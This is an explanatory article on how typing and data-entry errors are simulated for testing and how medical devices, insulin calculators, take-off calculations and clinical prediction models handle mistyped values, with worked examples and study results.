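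Lapses are failures of memory. The probability that the user forgets to type a character is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time since the user last checked the text and *k* now stands for forgetfulness. The longer users go without checking, the more likely they are to lose their place.

The model's third source of error is poor observation. The probability of overlooking a typing error while proofreading is *p*₀*e*^(−*T*), where *T* is the time spent checking, so it falls as the user checks for longer. The finger may also hide the key it is about to hit. Shi and colleagues class these errors as mistakes, because the user wrongly believes that nothing is wrong. But Typoist does not cover users who misunderstand what to type, such as someone who gives their weight in the wrong unit.

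A controller decides where to look, what to tap and when to go back and correct something. The researchers trained it by trial and error, with a reward that falls with the errors left in the text and the time taken, so a simulated user can be careful or hasty. In one run, a simulated user typing "welcome to chi" left out the "l" and corrected it, typed "e" instead of "w" and corrected that, then tapped the last "i" twice and submitted the text without noticing.

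To check the model, Shi and colleagues compared it with the experiments in which people typed on touchscreens without correcting anything. In each cell, the first figure is for people and the second for Typoist:

| Group | Insertions | Omissions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 0.25% / 0.36% | 0.17% / 0.16% | 3.47% / 2.50% |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 6.63% / 2.75% | 1.13% / 2.24% | 12.38% / 12.90% |
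| Older people | 4.60% / 0.48% | 10.80% / 10.12% | 5.80% / 4.82% |

Typoist reproduced the most common error in each group and ranked the kinds of error in the right order, but it produced far too few extra letters for the older people and the people with Parkinson's disease. Its other matches are less impressive because the researchers had adjusted the simulated users to resemble each group. A stricter test would compare its predictions with the errors of people whose data was not used in the adjustment.

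Typoist matched people less well on the errors left in a text after correction, which are the ones that reach another system. People using Google's phone keyboard without autocorrection or other aids left 1.78% substitutions, 0.97% insertions and 0.94% omissions, while Typoist left 6.38% substitutions and almost nothing else. In a statistical comparison, it matched these typists on only two of seven measures, though it had matched the careful Finnish typists in the laboratory on six of seven.

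Typoist can still help keyboard designers, because it shows how a design change might affect different users before anyone builds it. A tester who only needs misspelled sentences may do better to draw errors in the proportions that Palin and colleagues measured. MulTypo, which misspells questions put to language models, does not simulate a typist. Typoist was also tested on phrases, not number pads, so it offers no ready-made errors for a dose or a weight.

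### Errors in tables of data

A prediction model usually receives a row of a table, such as one patient's age, weight and blood pressure. The tester has to decide which cells to corrupt and how.

tab_err is a free software library for this purpose from a research group at the Berliner Hochschule für Technik. It follows an error model that the group published in 2025 under the title *Towards realistic error models for tabular data*. As Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *CURED*, summarise it, the model has three parts: the type of error, the proportion of cells affected, and the mechanism that determines where the errors fall. The tester can combine them freely.

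The library offers eleven types of error. Some imitate human mistakes fairly closely. The one for typing errors replaces a letter with one from a neighboring key, chosen with equal probability. It assumes an American QWERTY keyboard unless the tester chooses another layout. By default it alters every tenth word in a cell, and always at least one. Other types multiply a number as if someone had used the wrong unit, swap the parts of a date or address, delete a value, or exchange one category for another. A few have little to do with typing, such as text garbled by the wrong character encoding.

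The mechanism is the more original part. It extends a theory of missing data that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. Errors can fall in three ways, shown here for a column of patients' weights:

| Mechanism | What the errors depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors completely at random | Nothing in the table | Any weight is equally likely to be wrong |
| Errors at random | Another column | Weights recorded on the night shift are wrong more often |
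| Errors not at random | The value itself | Weights of 100 kg or more are wrong more often |

The names are confusing, since "at random" here means that the errors depend on another column, but the distinction can change the result of a test. For example, clerks might sometimes drop the first digit of a three-digit weight, recording 160 kg as 60 kg. Every such error makes a heavy patient look light, and 60 kg is a believable weight. If heavy patients are rare, a prediction model's average accuracy will hardly change, even though its estimates for many of them are badly wrong. A test that spread the same number of errors evenly over all patients would hide this problem.

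To choose a mechanism sensibly, a tester needs to know how real errors are distributed. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding this out from a table in which the wrong cells are already marked. The method trains a model to predict where the errors are. If this model does no better than one trained on shuffled marks, the errors probably occur completely at random. If it does better, it is trained again without the column that contains the errors. If its predictions then get worse, the errors depend on the values in that column.

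The researchers tested this on 101 tables from which they had deleted values with tab_err. Averaged over all the error rates, they identified the mechanism correctly in about 89% of cases. Errors that depended on the value itself were the hardest to recognise, partly because other columns often contain much the same information. For example, a patient's height and waist measurement would partly reveal a missing weight.

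Two things limit the method's use for real typing errors. First, it needs the correct values as well as the marks. When Jung and colleagues gave it only the damaged tables, it almost never recognised errors that were completely at random, although they expect this problem only with missing values. Second, they tested it with 10% to 90% of a column damaged, while a clerk typing from a form gets well under 1% of fields wrong. Data typed independently by two people would be a natural choice for trying the method, because it would supply both the marks and the corrected values.

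Tests in this field often use unrealistically high error rates. In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation*, Akella, Narayanam and colleagues (2025) tested programs that search tables for errors. For the test, they damaged 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells in ten tables with keyboard slips, two kinds of missing value, swapped cells and random noise. The lowest of these rates is more than 30 times the pooled error rate for data typed in only once.

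The error rate can change which program scores higher. Akella and colleagues scored each program from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it found every error and raised no false alarms. On a table of census data with 10% of cells damaged, an existing program, ED2, scored 0.96 and their own scored 0.94. With 30% damaged, ED2 scored 0.36 and theirs scored 0.63. Neither result shows which program would do better if only three cells in a thousand were wrong.

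### Learning errors from real tables

A tester can also train a language model on real errors instead of writing rules for them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with TableEG in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta lets others adapt. They trained it further on public tables about hospitals, flights, beers and other subjects, in which people had marked the errors and their corrections.

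Each training example consists of an instruction, a piece of a table and the desired answer. For error generation, the piece is correct, and the answer names a cell, an error type and a wrong value to put there. The researchers also trained the model to find and correct errors, and to do simple exercises such as swapping columns, because language models process text in sequence and easily lose track of rows and columns.

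A tester gives TableEG a clean table, an error rate and a mix of four error types: outliers, missing values, values in the wrong format, and values that break a rule connecting several cells. A program shows the model a few rows at a time and enters the wrong values it generates into the table, never altering the same cell twice, until the table has enough errors.

Liu and colleagues compare TableEG's errors with those of BART, an older program that follows fixed rules. In a table of films, BART changed "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". TableEG replaced the title with "The Truman Show" and the running time with "521 min". A person copying a list could easily enter the wrong film, which is much harder to detect than a stray X.

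TableEG averaged 78% on a measure of how closely generated errors resembled real ones, compared with 49% for BART and 50% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model without the special training. But the measure may favour TableEG, because it compares errors using TableEG's own internal representation of text. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its score does not show how well a current model could do with only a good instruction.

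The researchers also measured how the errors were spread over the columns, a comparison that does not involve TableEG's internal representation. A score of 100 means the same spread as in the real data. TableEG scored 82 on the flight table, higher than BART (35) and GPT-3.5 (45). It scored only 40 on the beer table, but this was still higher than BART (16) and GPT-3.5 (5). TableEG had been trained on both tables, except for a tenth of the data that the researchers had set aside.

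The researchers also ran existing error-finding programs on real and generated errors. If the generated errors are realistic, both kinds should be about equally hard to find. On a table of film data, the best program, Raha, did almost as well on the generated errors (0.87) as on the real ones (0.92). On a marketing survey, it scored 0.59 on the generated errors but only 0.36 on the real ones, so a developer who relied on TableEG there would have overestimated the program.

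The origin of the training data is a bigger problem for testing how systems handle user input. Many of the errors in these tables came from merging databases that wrote company names or film genres differently, or from extreme sensor readings, rather than from people filling in fields. A model trained on them learns what dirty databases look like. To imitate the mistakes of nurses or bank customers, it would need examples of their entries paired with the values they intended, and such records are scarce.

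### Four wrong versions of 6.8

The infusion rate of 6.8 millilitres an hour shows how much the choice of method matters. Each of these four wrong values results from one simple error:

| Value | What the person did | Factor | Methods that produce it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | Lost the decimal point | 10 | ConfErr, simulated key presses, tab_err |
| 66.8 | Pressed the 6 twice | 9.8 | Simulated key presses |
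| 9.8 | Hit the 9 next to the 6 | 1.4 | Simulated key presses; ConfErr with a map of a number pad |
| 8.6 | Swapped the two digits | 1.3 | tab_err |

A lost decimal point is the easiest error to generate. ConfErr and the simulated key presses leave out a character. In tab_err, the tester can delete the point from a number stored as text or multiply the number by ten, as if the unit were wrong. ConfErr can also swap the point and the 8 in 6.8 to give "68.", which most software would read as 68.

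Doubling the 6 in 6.8 gives 66.8, which is slightly less than ten times the intended rate. A test that counts only errors out by a factor of ten would miss it, although the patient would receive almost the same overdose as with 68. Doubling the 8 gives 6.88, which is only about 1% too high. The simulation by Thimbleby and colleagues includes repeated keys as a separate kind of error. ConfErr adds characters from nearby keys, so it would be more likely to produce 67.8 than 66.8.

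The 9 key is next to the 6 on a number pad, but in the top row of a computer keyboard the digits beside the 6 are 5 and 7. A program with a map of that keyboard therefore turns 6.8 into 5.8 or 7.8. tab_err does this with its standard layout if the number is stored as text. The simulated key presses can replace any key with another, so they can produce 9.8, but they don't favour neighbouring keys.

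Swapping the digits in 6.8 to produce 8.6 is surprisingly hard, given that anagrams were among the most common errors that Wiseman, Cairns and Cox collected. ConfErr and the simulated key presses exchange only adjacent characters, and the decimal point lies between the digits. One exchange gives .68 or 68., and reaching 8.6 takes three. In tab_err, the tester can treat the number as text with two parts separated by a point, and reversing the parts should give 8.6.

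Boundary-value tests would include these numbers only by coincidence. A fuzzer might send any of them, but there would be no record that the user wanted 6.8. TableEG could produce all four in principle, but the tester can request only a broad type such as an outlier, not a particular slip. Typoist can simulate missing, doubled and neighbouring keys, but it would need a number pad and data from people using one before it could generate these errors.

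## What forms, calculators and devices do with a wrong value

Before a device can check or use a number, it has to turn the typed characters into a value. If the characters do not form a proper number, the value depends on how a programmer happened to handle that case. Thimbleby and Cairns keyed a number with two decimal points, 1.2.3, into ten products and got nine different results:

| Product | Result | What the product did |
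|---|---|---|
| Xeloda kidney-function calculator | 123 | Ignored both decimal points |
| Wolfram Alpha search engine | 6 | Multiplied 1 × 2 × 3 |
| Microsoft Word's calculating tool | 1.5 | Added 1.2 and 0.3 |
| Graseby 3400 infusion pump | 1.3 | Restarted the decimal part at the second point |
| Casio HS-8V calculator | 1.23 | Ignored the second point |
| DrugInfusion, an iPhone app | 1.2 | Ended the number at the second point |
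| Graseby 500 infusion pump | 1.2 | Dropped everything after the first decimal digit |
| Mathematica, a mathematics program | 0.36 | Multiplied 1.2 by 0.3 |
| Microsoft Excel | 0 | Stored it as text, which may count as zero |
| OpenOffice spreadsheet | 01/02/03 | Turned it into a date |

Someone who types 1.2.3 may have meant 1.23, 12.3 or 1.2, so the safe response is to refuse the entry, but none of the ten products did. Even the two Graseby pumps handled the second decimal point differently, so a nurse who used both could not rely on one rule.

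Devices can also record the wrong value when the user types a number correctly. The Graseby 3400 starts the number again, without warning, if the user takes more than about four seconds over it, so a nurse who pauses while keying 1.9 may get 9. If the user changes the units, the digits already typed stay in place, so typing 99, changing the units and typing 1 gives 991. Many devices also show "0." both before the user types anything and after the user types a zero and a point, but pressing 5 gives 5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

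Programming languages cause part of the problem. In 2010, two of JavaScript's standard functions misread some input without reporting an error. The one for decimal numbers turned "1.2.3" into 1.2, and the one for whole numbers turned "08", which someone might type for August, into 0.

### Blocking errors during typing

Thimbleby and Cairns built a demonstration keypad that checks the number after every key press. It uses Institute for Safe Medication Practices rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted in 2006. A dose below one needs a zero before the decimal point (0.5, not .5), and a whole number must not end in a point and a zero (1, not 1.0), because a reader who overlooks the point would see 5 or 10. Thimbleby and Cairns added rules against a second decimal point and unnecessary zeros at the front.

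The display starts empty, which removes the ambiguity of "0.", and then shows exactly what the user has typed. Suppose a nurse who wants 6.8 presses the decimal point twice:

| Typed so far | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Valid number | Highlights the Enter key |
| 6. | Incomplete, but could become valid | Shows a "continue" symbol |
| 6.. | Cannot become valid | Beeps, turns the screen red and shows an error message |

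Pressing Enter in the second or third state produces an error. If the nurse keeps typing after the beep, the message changes to an instruction to delete or clear the entry. Delete removes one character, so "6.." becomes "6." and the nurse can type the 8 to get 6.8. The same correction on the 2015 iPhone calculator produced 68.

Thimbleby and Cairns claim that blocking invalid numbers roughly halves the probability of an out-by-10 error. They calculated this without testing users. The result surprised them, so they repeated the analysis using three methods, with two programmers working independently, and the results of all three methods agreed.

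The calculation assumes that users want every number from 0.01 to 99.99 equally often. At each key press, the user hits a wrong key with probability *e*. The wrong key either adds a wrong character or ends the number too early, as when the user hits Enter by accident. The ratio of early endings to wrong characters is *k*. Thimbleby and Cairns considered values of *k* from 0.5 to 10 realistic, since many devices treat any key except a digit or a point as the end of the number. The interface blocked these shares of the out-by-10 errors:

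| *k* | *e* = 1% | *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 2 | 45% | 48% |
| 10 | 53% | 55% |

The benefit therefore depends very little on how often users make errors, but it does depend on *k*, which nobody had measured. The word "halved" is accurate only if early endings are several times as common as wrong characters.

It also matters which errors the interface blocks. If a user who wants 25.13 ends the entry after the first digit, the interface accepts the result, 2, because it is a valid number. It blocks the entry if the user ends it before typing anything. A rough calculation on the same assumptions suggests that these blank entries account for most of the blocked errors, and a pump could catch them just by refusing to start without a number. The model also leaves out missing and doubled key presses. The interface would have accepted the 68 that led to the fatal infusion.

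Thimbleby and Cairns acknowledge that they have no data from real use. Blocking might make people less careful, or an embarrassing beep might make them nervous and cause more errors. Still, the interface doesn't hinder users who type correctly, and it removes a class of errors that no device should accept.

Newer devices still misread decimal points. The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that patients can control with a phone. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App*, the app's dose calculator ignored a decimal point if it was the first character, so a patient who typed .2 could receive 2 units instead of 0.2. Insulet had received two reports of adverse events when it published its *Medical Device Correction* (2023). A corrected version came out on 7 December 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues Class I recall label* (2024). The demonstration keypad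 would have rejected .2 as soon as the patient typed the decimal point.

The iPhone version had a different fault. According to an FDA record of a May 2025 recall, the app did not recognise the decimal comma on phones set to a region that uses one, so 0.1 could become 1. Another FDA record describes how a digit could appear twice if the patient pressed it once while magnifying the field, an error that looks just like a slip by the patient.

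### Insulin calculators

People with diabetes who inject insulin before meals have to work out each dose from the carbohydrate in the meal and their blood glucose. Too much insulin can push their glucose dangerously low, while too little leaves it high. Many people use a phone app for the calculation. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) tested how such apps handle wrong and missing entries.

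The researchers searched the British app stores in August 2013 and found 46 calculators in English, 21 for Android and 25 for Apple devices. They counted nine apps twice because these were available for both. Two reviewers independently assessed each app using made-up patient data that included missing and extreme values. For the 21 apps whose formula they could identify, they also compared the app's doses with those the formula gives over a wide range of entries.

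In 42 of the 46 apps (91%), at least one numeric field had no check against plausible limits, and 24 apps had no such check on any field. A few apps accepted letters in number fields. Twenty-seven apps (59%) calculated a result with one or more values missing. Eleven apps marked extreme values with a message or a colour, but only one blocked the calculation.

Of the 19 apps in which the user had to press a button to calculate the dose, 14 left the old dose on the screen after the user changed an entry. A patient who corrected a typing error could therefore still read the wrong dose.

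The formulas were much the same across the apps:

Dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate factor + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor

The carbohydrate factor is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose a patient needs one unit for every 10 g and has a sensitivity factor of 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The patient is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose level of 10 mmol/L, with a target of 6. The correct dose is 8 units:

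| Entry | Calculation | Dose in units |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 60/10 + (10 − 6)/2 | 8 |
| 600 g instead of 60 g | 600/10 + (10 − 6)/2 | 62 |
| 80 g instead of 60 g | 80/10 + (10 − 6)/2 | 10 |
| Glucose missing and read as zero | 60/10 + (0 − 6)/2 | 3 |
| Glucose entered as 180, in the wrong unit | 60/10 + (180 − 6)/2 | 93 |

The last error is easy to make because some countries measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 180 mg/dL is the same as 10 mmol/L. The patient may copy the number correctly from a meter and still get almost twelve times the right dose.

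Thirteen of the apps read a missing glucose value as zero. Huckvale and colleagues point out that this is never clinically appropriate, and a living patient can't have a glucose level of zero. In this example, the error makes the dose 5 units too small, which would leave the patient's glucose about 10 mmol/L above the target. A user couldn't tell from the output that the dose is wrong, because 3 units is an ordinary dose.

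The carbohydrate factor can cause a larger error. American apps took it in grams per unit, while most German ones took the inverse, and half of all the apps did not explain which form to enter. If this patient typed 10 into an app that used units per gram, the app would multiply 60 by 10 and recommend 600 units for the meal alone. Typing 0.1 into an app that used grams per unit would also give 600, because the app would divide 60 by 0.1. This is why confusing the two forms always leads to an overdose, as Huckvale and colleagues observe.

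The study tested the apps and has no evidence on how many patients were harmed. Its figures are also old. By the end of the nine-month review, developers had updated 18 of the 41 apps still on sale but fixed only one of the known faults.

No later study appears to have repeated these tests on a comparable range of apps. The closest is *Bolus Calculator review* (Purcell and Leveridge, 2020), in which two dietitians in England tried five apps with correct entries and listed their features, including several limits. Hedia accepted at most 300 g of carbohydrate and a glucose level of at most 33.3 mmol/L, and recommended no more than 50 units. mySugr gave no advice if glucose was above 27.7 mmol/L or too low. MyLife limited the dose to 10 units by default, and the user could change this limit to anything from 0.5 to 30.

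These limits are better than what most apps offered in 2013, but five apps chosen by dietitians for their patients may not be typical. Josip Car, who worked on the 2015 study, examined 371 diabetes apps with colleagues in 2019. They looked at alerts and did not test how the apps handled typing errors. According to medwireNews, 58.8% of the apps warned of low glucose, but only about a fifth of those suggested what to do, such as measuring again. Pathak, Bain and Pacifici (2020) found in *An App a Day* that only 16 of the 71 diabetes apps they identified were regulated.

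Even with approved calculators, patients must do much of the checking themselves. The manual for the mySugr calculator calls it an approved medical product but warns that it will not work correctly if the user enters an inaccurate carbohydrate count or mistypes a factor. The manual makes the user responsible for verifying the dose.

### Hard and soft limits

Hedia's limit of 300 g would block an entry of 600 g but not one of 80 g. The smaller error adds 2 units to the dose, and at 2 mmol/L per unit, the patient's glucose would fall to about 2 mmol/L instead of 6, which is dangerously low. No fixed limit can prevent this, because 80 g is a normal meal.

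A hard limit must accept rare but true values, so it usually accepts many wrong ones too. Glucose is an exception. A reading of 33.3 mg/dL is less than 2 mmol/L, so low that the patient needs sugar, not insulin. Almost any mg/dL reading that a patient would use to calculate a dose is therefore above 33.3, and Hedia's limit would catch nearly all confusions of the two units.

Limits on the result can catch errors that limits on the entries miss. A maximum dose of 50 units stops the 62-unit and 93-unit doses, and also the 600 units that result from confusing the carbohydrate factor, even if the app has no limit on that factor. It does not catch the 3 units from a missing glucose value. MyLife's preset maximum of 10 units would stop the same three overdoses but would just let the 80 g error through.

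Soft limits can be tighter, because a user with an unusual but correct value can continue. They can also be set for each user. The app described in *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps* warned users when a glucose entry exceeded their own limits, and showed a message for any entry above 25 mmol/L. A personal limit is more useful than a general one if the patient's values vary little. A warning at 80 g makes sense for a patient who rarely eats more than 70 g at a meal, but it would annoy many others.

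Where only certain values are possible, checking input against a list works better than checking it against a range. Thimbleby and Cairns give the example of a system that accepts only 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. If a user who wants 20 types 30, a range check from 1 to 100 would accept it, but a check against the list would reject it.

People override soft limits, so wrong values can still get through. Because errors are rare, a tight limit mostly produces warnings about correct entries, and users learn that dismissing the warning is nearly always right. Dismissing it also takes one key press, while checking the number may mean finding the patient's chart. A user who has made a slip usually believes that the entry is correct, as the trader at Citigroup did. Some systems also let users turn the warning off, as the glucose app did.

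A warning is more likely to help if it gives the user new information instead of asking whether they are sure. For example, Thimbleby and Cairns suggest that a device could speak the number aloud and add "no decimal point" when there isn't one. A nurse who believed the display showed 6.8 would then have a reason to look again. They did not test this, and spoken numbers might be hard to hear on a noisy ward.

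### The Melbourne take-off

A second person can check an entry, but that check can fail for the same reasons as a warning. On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was preparing to fly from Melbourne to Dubai. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) traces one wrong digit through the whole procedure.

The aircraft's own computer gave its take-off weight as 361.9 tonnes. The crew used a separate laptop to calculate the take-off speeds and engine power. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9. The laptop accepted this and produced settings for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. It had no data connection to the aircraft's computer, so it could not compare the two weights.

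The crew had several chances to notice:

- **Comparing the weights:** The captain should have compared the laptop's weight aloud with the one in the aircraft's computer. This check did not take place, probably because the cockpit was busy and the first officer was confirming the departure clearance by radio.
- **Comparing the settings:** The captain typed the laptop's results into the aircraft's computer, and the two pilots compared them with the flight plan. They matched, because the first officer had copied the same wrong results onto the plan.
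- **Reading the weights aloud:** The first officer read 361.9 from the aircraft's computer, then looked at the 262.9 on the flight plan and read it as 326.9. He immediately changed this to 362.9 and corrected the first digit on the plan, thinking that he had copied it wrongly from the laptop.
- **Comparing a speed:** Both computers calculated a speed that depends mainly on the aircraft's weight. The two results should have been within 2 knots of each other, but one was 265 and the other 225. The captain accepted them, possibly because he expected any difference to be in the last digit and both ended in 5.

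The first officer raised the nose at the calculated speed, but the aircraft was too slow to fly and its tail hit the runway. The captain applied full power. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, took off from the grass beyond it and struck a light and several antennae. It circled while the crew dumped fuel, then landed safely. The crew discovered the wrong weight only while preparing to land, according to the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009).

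The correct weight was only 1.38 times the weight the laptop used, so the error was smaller than an out-by-2 error. The figure 262.9 did not look odd either. In the previous two months, the crew had flown aircraft weighing between about 150 and 370 tonnes at take-off, and both pilots had flown this type at between 200 and 300 tonnes. They told the investigators that the take-off figures had become "just numbers". A range check wide enough for the aircraft's normal flights would have accepted the entry.

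The pilots also had reason to trust the result, because the laptop had been reliable before. The procedure called for three comparisons of the take-off weight within a short time, which may have made each one seem unnecessary. A check that almost never finds an error gets less attention, much as frequent warnings do. The ATSB cites a 2004 observational study in which airline crews detected fewer than half of their errors, and checklists and similar defences caught only 0.8%.

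Adding a tonne also made the comparison harder. The correct entry would have differed from the weight in the aircraft's computer, so the crew could not just check that the two numbers were the same.

Other crews had made almost the same error. The ATSB describes an earlier Boeing 747 accident in which the first officer wrote down 247,400 kg instead of 347,400. The aircraft's computer had the right weight and had calculated take-off speeds from it, but it let the captain replace them with speeds about 20 knots different without a warning. In Shanghai in 2005, a pilot entered the weight without fuel where the software required the total take-off weight. In Halifax, Canada, in 2004, an accident involving wrong take-off figures killed all seven people on board a Boeing 747 freighter.

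These errors are much easier to catch by comparing fields than by limiting the values each one accepts. The ATSB describes a check in which pilots would have to enter the weight without fuel, the weight of the fuel and the total, and the laptop would check that the first two add up to the third. This would catch a wrong first digit in any one of them. It would also catch a pilot entering the weight without fuel as the total, unless the pilot also left out the weight of the fuel.

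Emirates required each pilot to calculate the take-off settings independently, and provided a second laptop on aircraft that lacked one. Like double entry of paper forms, this catches a slip unless both pilots make the same one. It offers less protection if both copy from the same wrong document.

Airbus developed software that checks take-off speeds without relying on the pilots to compare anything. It calculates limits for the speeds from the weight in the aircraft's own computer and displays a message if the speeds the crew enters fall outside them. The message appeared in a simulation with the figures from Melbourne. The check works only if the aircraft's computer has the right weight, as it did in Melbourne.

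## What prediction models do with a wrong value

Once a form has accepted a wrong value, a prediction model treats it like any other. Most models can produce an answer for any number, including numbers far outside the range of the data used to fit them. The answer for a wrong value therefore looks as precise as the answer for a right one. The size of the error depends on the model's mathematical form.

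### One creatinine value

Logistic regression, one of the commonest kinds of prediction model in medicine, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model then converts this into a risk:

Risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

Take an invented model with a single input, creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

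Log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × creatinine in mg/dL

Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL and a doctor types it into an online version of the model:

| What the model receives | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, the correct value | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2.0, from hitting the next key | −1.4 | 20% |
| 10, from losing the decimal point | 5.0 | 99% |
| 88, the same result in µmol/L | 67.4 | Nearly 100% |
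| Nothing, which the software reads as zero | −3.0 | 5% |

Each extra mg/dL of creatinine adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so nine extra mg/dL multiply them by more than 1,300. The developers may have had few patients with a value of 10 and surely had none with 88, but the formula extends the same straight line to both. Adding more inputs doesn't help much, because the other terms in the sum will rarely be large enough to offset 67.

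Errors in the other direction can make a high-risk patient look low-risk. This model predicts a 73% risk for someone with a creatinine of 5.0, but only 7% if the value is entered as 0.5. Both creatinine values are plausible, so a range check would accept either.

### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and assigns the same risk to every patient who reaches the same end point. In an invented example, a tree gives a risk of 8% for creatinine up to 1.3, 20% for values up to 2.5 and 45% for anything higher. It gives 45% for 10, 88 and a million, because no question separates them. This limits the damage from a huge error, but a small error near a cutoff can change the risk more than it would in the logistic model. Typing 1.4 instead of 1.3 raises the tree's risk from 8% to 20%, but raises the logistic model's risk only from 12% to 13%.

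Random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many trees, also give predictions that stop changing once a value passes the last split. An impossible value gets the same predicted risk as a merely high one, so the output doesn't help find the error.

Many neural networks behave more like the logistic model. They commonly use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from such functions consists of straight pieces joined at bends. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that if one input keeps growing, it eventually passes the last bend and stays on one straight piece, because the number of pieces is finite. Under mild conditions, the network's raw outputs then grow without limit, and the probabilities calculated from them settle at fixed values.

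That answer is often very confident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that ReLU networks can reach arbitrarily high confidence far from their training data. Radial basis function networks, which respond to how close an input is to stored reference points, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes there. For a model that predicts death or survival, however, this would mean a predicted risk of death of about 50%, which a doctor could easily take as a sign that the patient is very sick.

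### Capping and filling in

Some developers cap extreme inputs, so that the model replaces any value above a limit with the limit itself. If the creatinine model silently caps its input at 5, both the mistyped 10 and the 88 give a risk of 73%. This is still more than seven times the correct risk, and arguably harder to spot as an error than 99%. The cap also applies to patients whose creatinine really is 10, which happens in severe kidney failure.

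Another approach is to delete extreme values and fill the gaps with estimates. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* describes hospital data with impossible blood glucose values of 99,999. The researchers removed extreme outliers using a rule based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. They acknowledge that some abnormal values may have been real and that deleting them could lose important clinical information. The data included only 76 deaths, so losing the true extremes of even a few patients who died could matter.

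Software also has to fill in values that nobody entered. Common choices are the average, a normal value or the patient's last measurement. In the creatinine example, filling an empty field with 1.0 is harmless if the patient's true value is about 1, but if the true value is 5.0, it lowers the predicted risk from 73% to 10%.

Reusing the last measurement until a new one arrives is usually better, but it can prolong an error. If a laboratory measures creatinine once a day and the model makes a prediction every hour, one mistyped result can distort 24 predictions in a row.

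A missing value can also be informative. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19 patients who went to intensive care so quickly that staff skipped their admission blood tests. The gaps in their records were a sign of severe illness, and filling them with normal values would have made these patients look healthy. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the model an extra input that records whether each value is real or filled in.

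Missing values may be more common in real use than in development. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes how a Danish team connected a model to a hospital's record system. The model uses 84 inputs to predict infection or the need for treatment in people with a form of leukaemia. In use, key inputs were missing unexpectedly often. According to the team, the results remained trustworthy because the model uses many inputs, handles missing values and measures the confidence of each prediction.

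Correcting errors in the training data by hand can make a model's predictions worse. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns against doing this if the software cannot repeat the corrections when the model is in use. The model is then trained on clean records but receives faulty ones.

Sáez and colleagues recommend that software tell the user about any automatic change to an input and calculate how much the change affects the result. In the creatinine example, the software could report that it had replaced 10 with 5, and that the risk would be 99% with the original value and 10% with a typical one. A doctor who saw this would have a good reason to check the laboratory report.

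### Adding errors to intensive-care data

*Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* (Sung, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) tests how input errors and delays affect predictions in intensive care. The researchers used the records of about 21,700 patients at a hospital in Seoul to develop neural networks that predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury from 19 inputs. They compared these networks with logistic regression and XGBoost.

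The error test added random noise to two randomly chosen vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, in 10% of the time sequence. The noise ranged from a thousandth of a vital sign's normal scale to the full scale. The test measured the effect with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

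At the largest noise level, the AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.270 with logistic regression, 0.073 with XGBoost and 0.0004 with the researchers' own network. The larger drop for logistic regression than for XGBoost is consistent with the models' forms, since a large input error can change a logistic model's predicted risk much more than a tree-based model's.

To test delays, the researchers deleted up to ten hours of readings for two vital signs and filled the gap with the last value before it. This made almost no difference to any model.

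The network's result is impressive but warrants caution. The noise followed a bell curve, so it rarely resembled a lost decimal point or a wrong unit. A network that ignored vital signs would also have passed this test perfectly. The tested network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 at a second hospital, but its inputs also included laboratory results, age and a measure of consciousness.

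### Average accuracy and the individual patient

The AUROC averages over all patients, so it can hide serious errors for a few of them. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* similarly argues that random errors may distort one patient's estimated risk but do not systematically bias the order in which a model ranks patients. It therefore recommends screening by rank where possible.

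This is reasonable for the list as a whole, but large errors are not spread evenly over it. In the creatinine example, a patient whose 1.0 was entered as 10 would rank near the top. A clinic that examined only the highest-ranked patients would see a higher proportion of typing errors than the whole list contains, and someone who really was at risk might not get a place.

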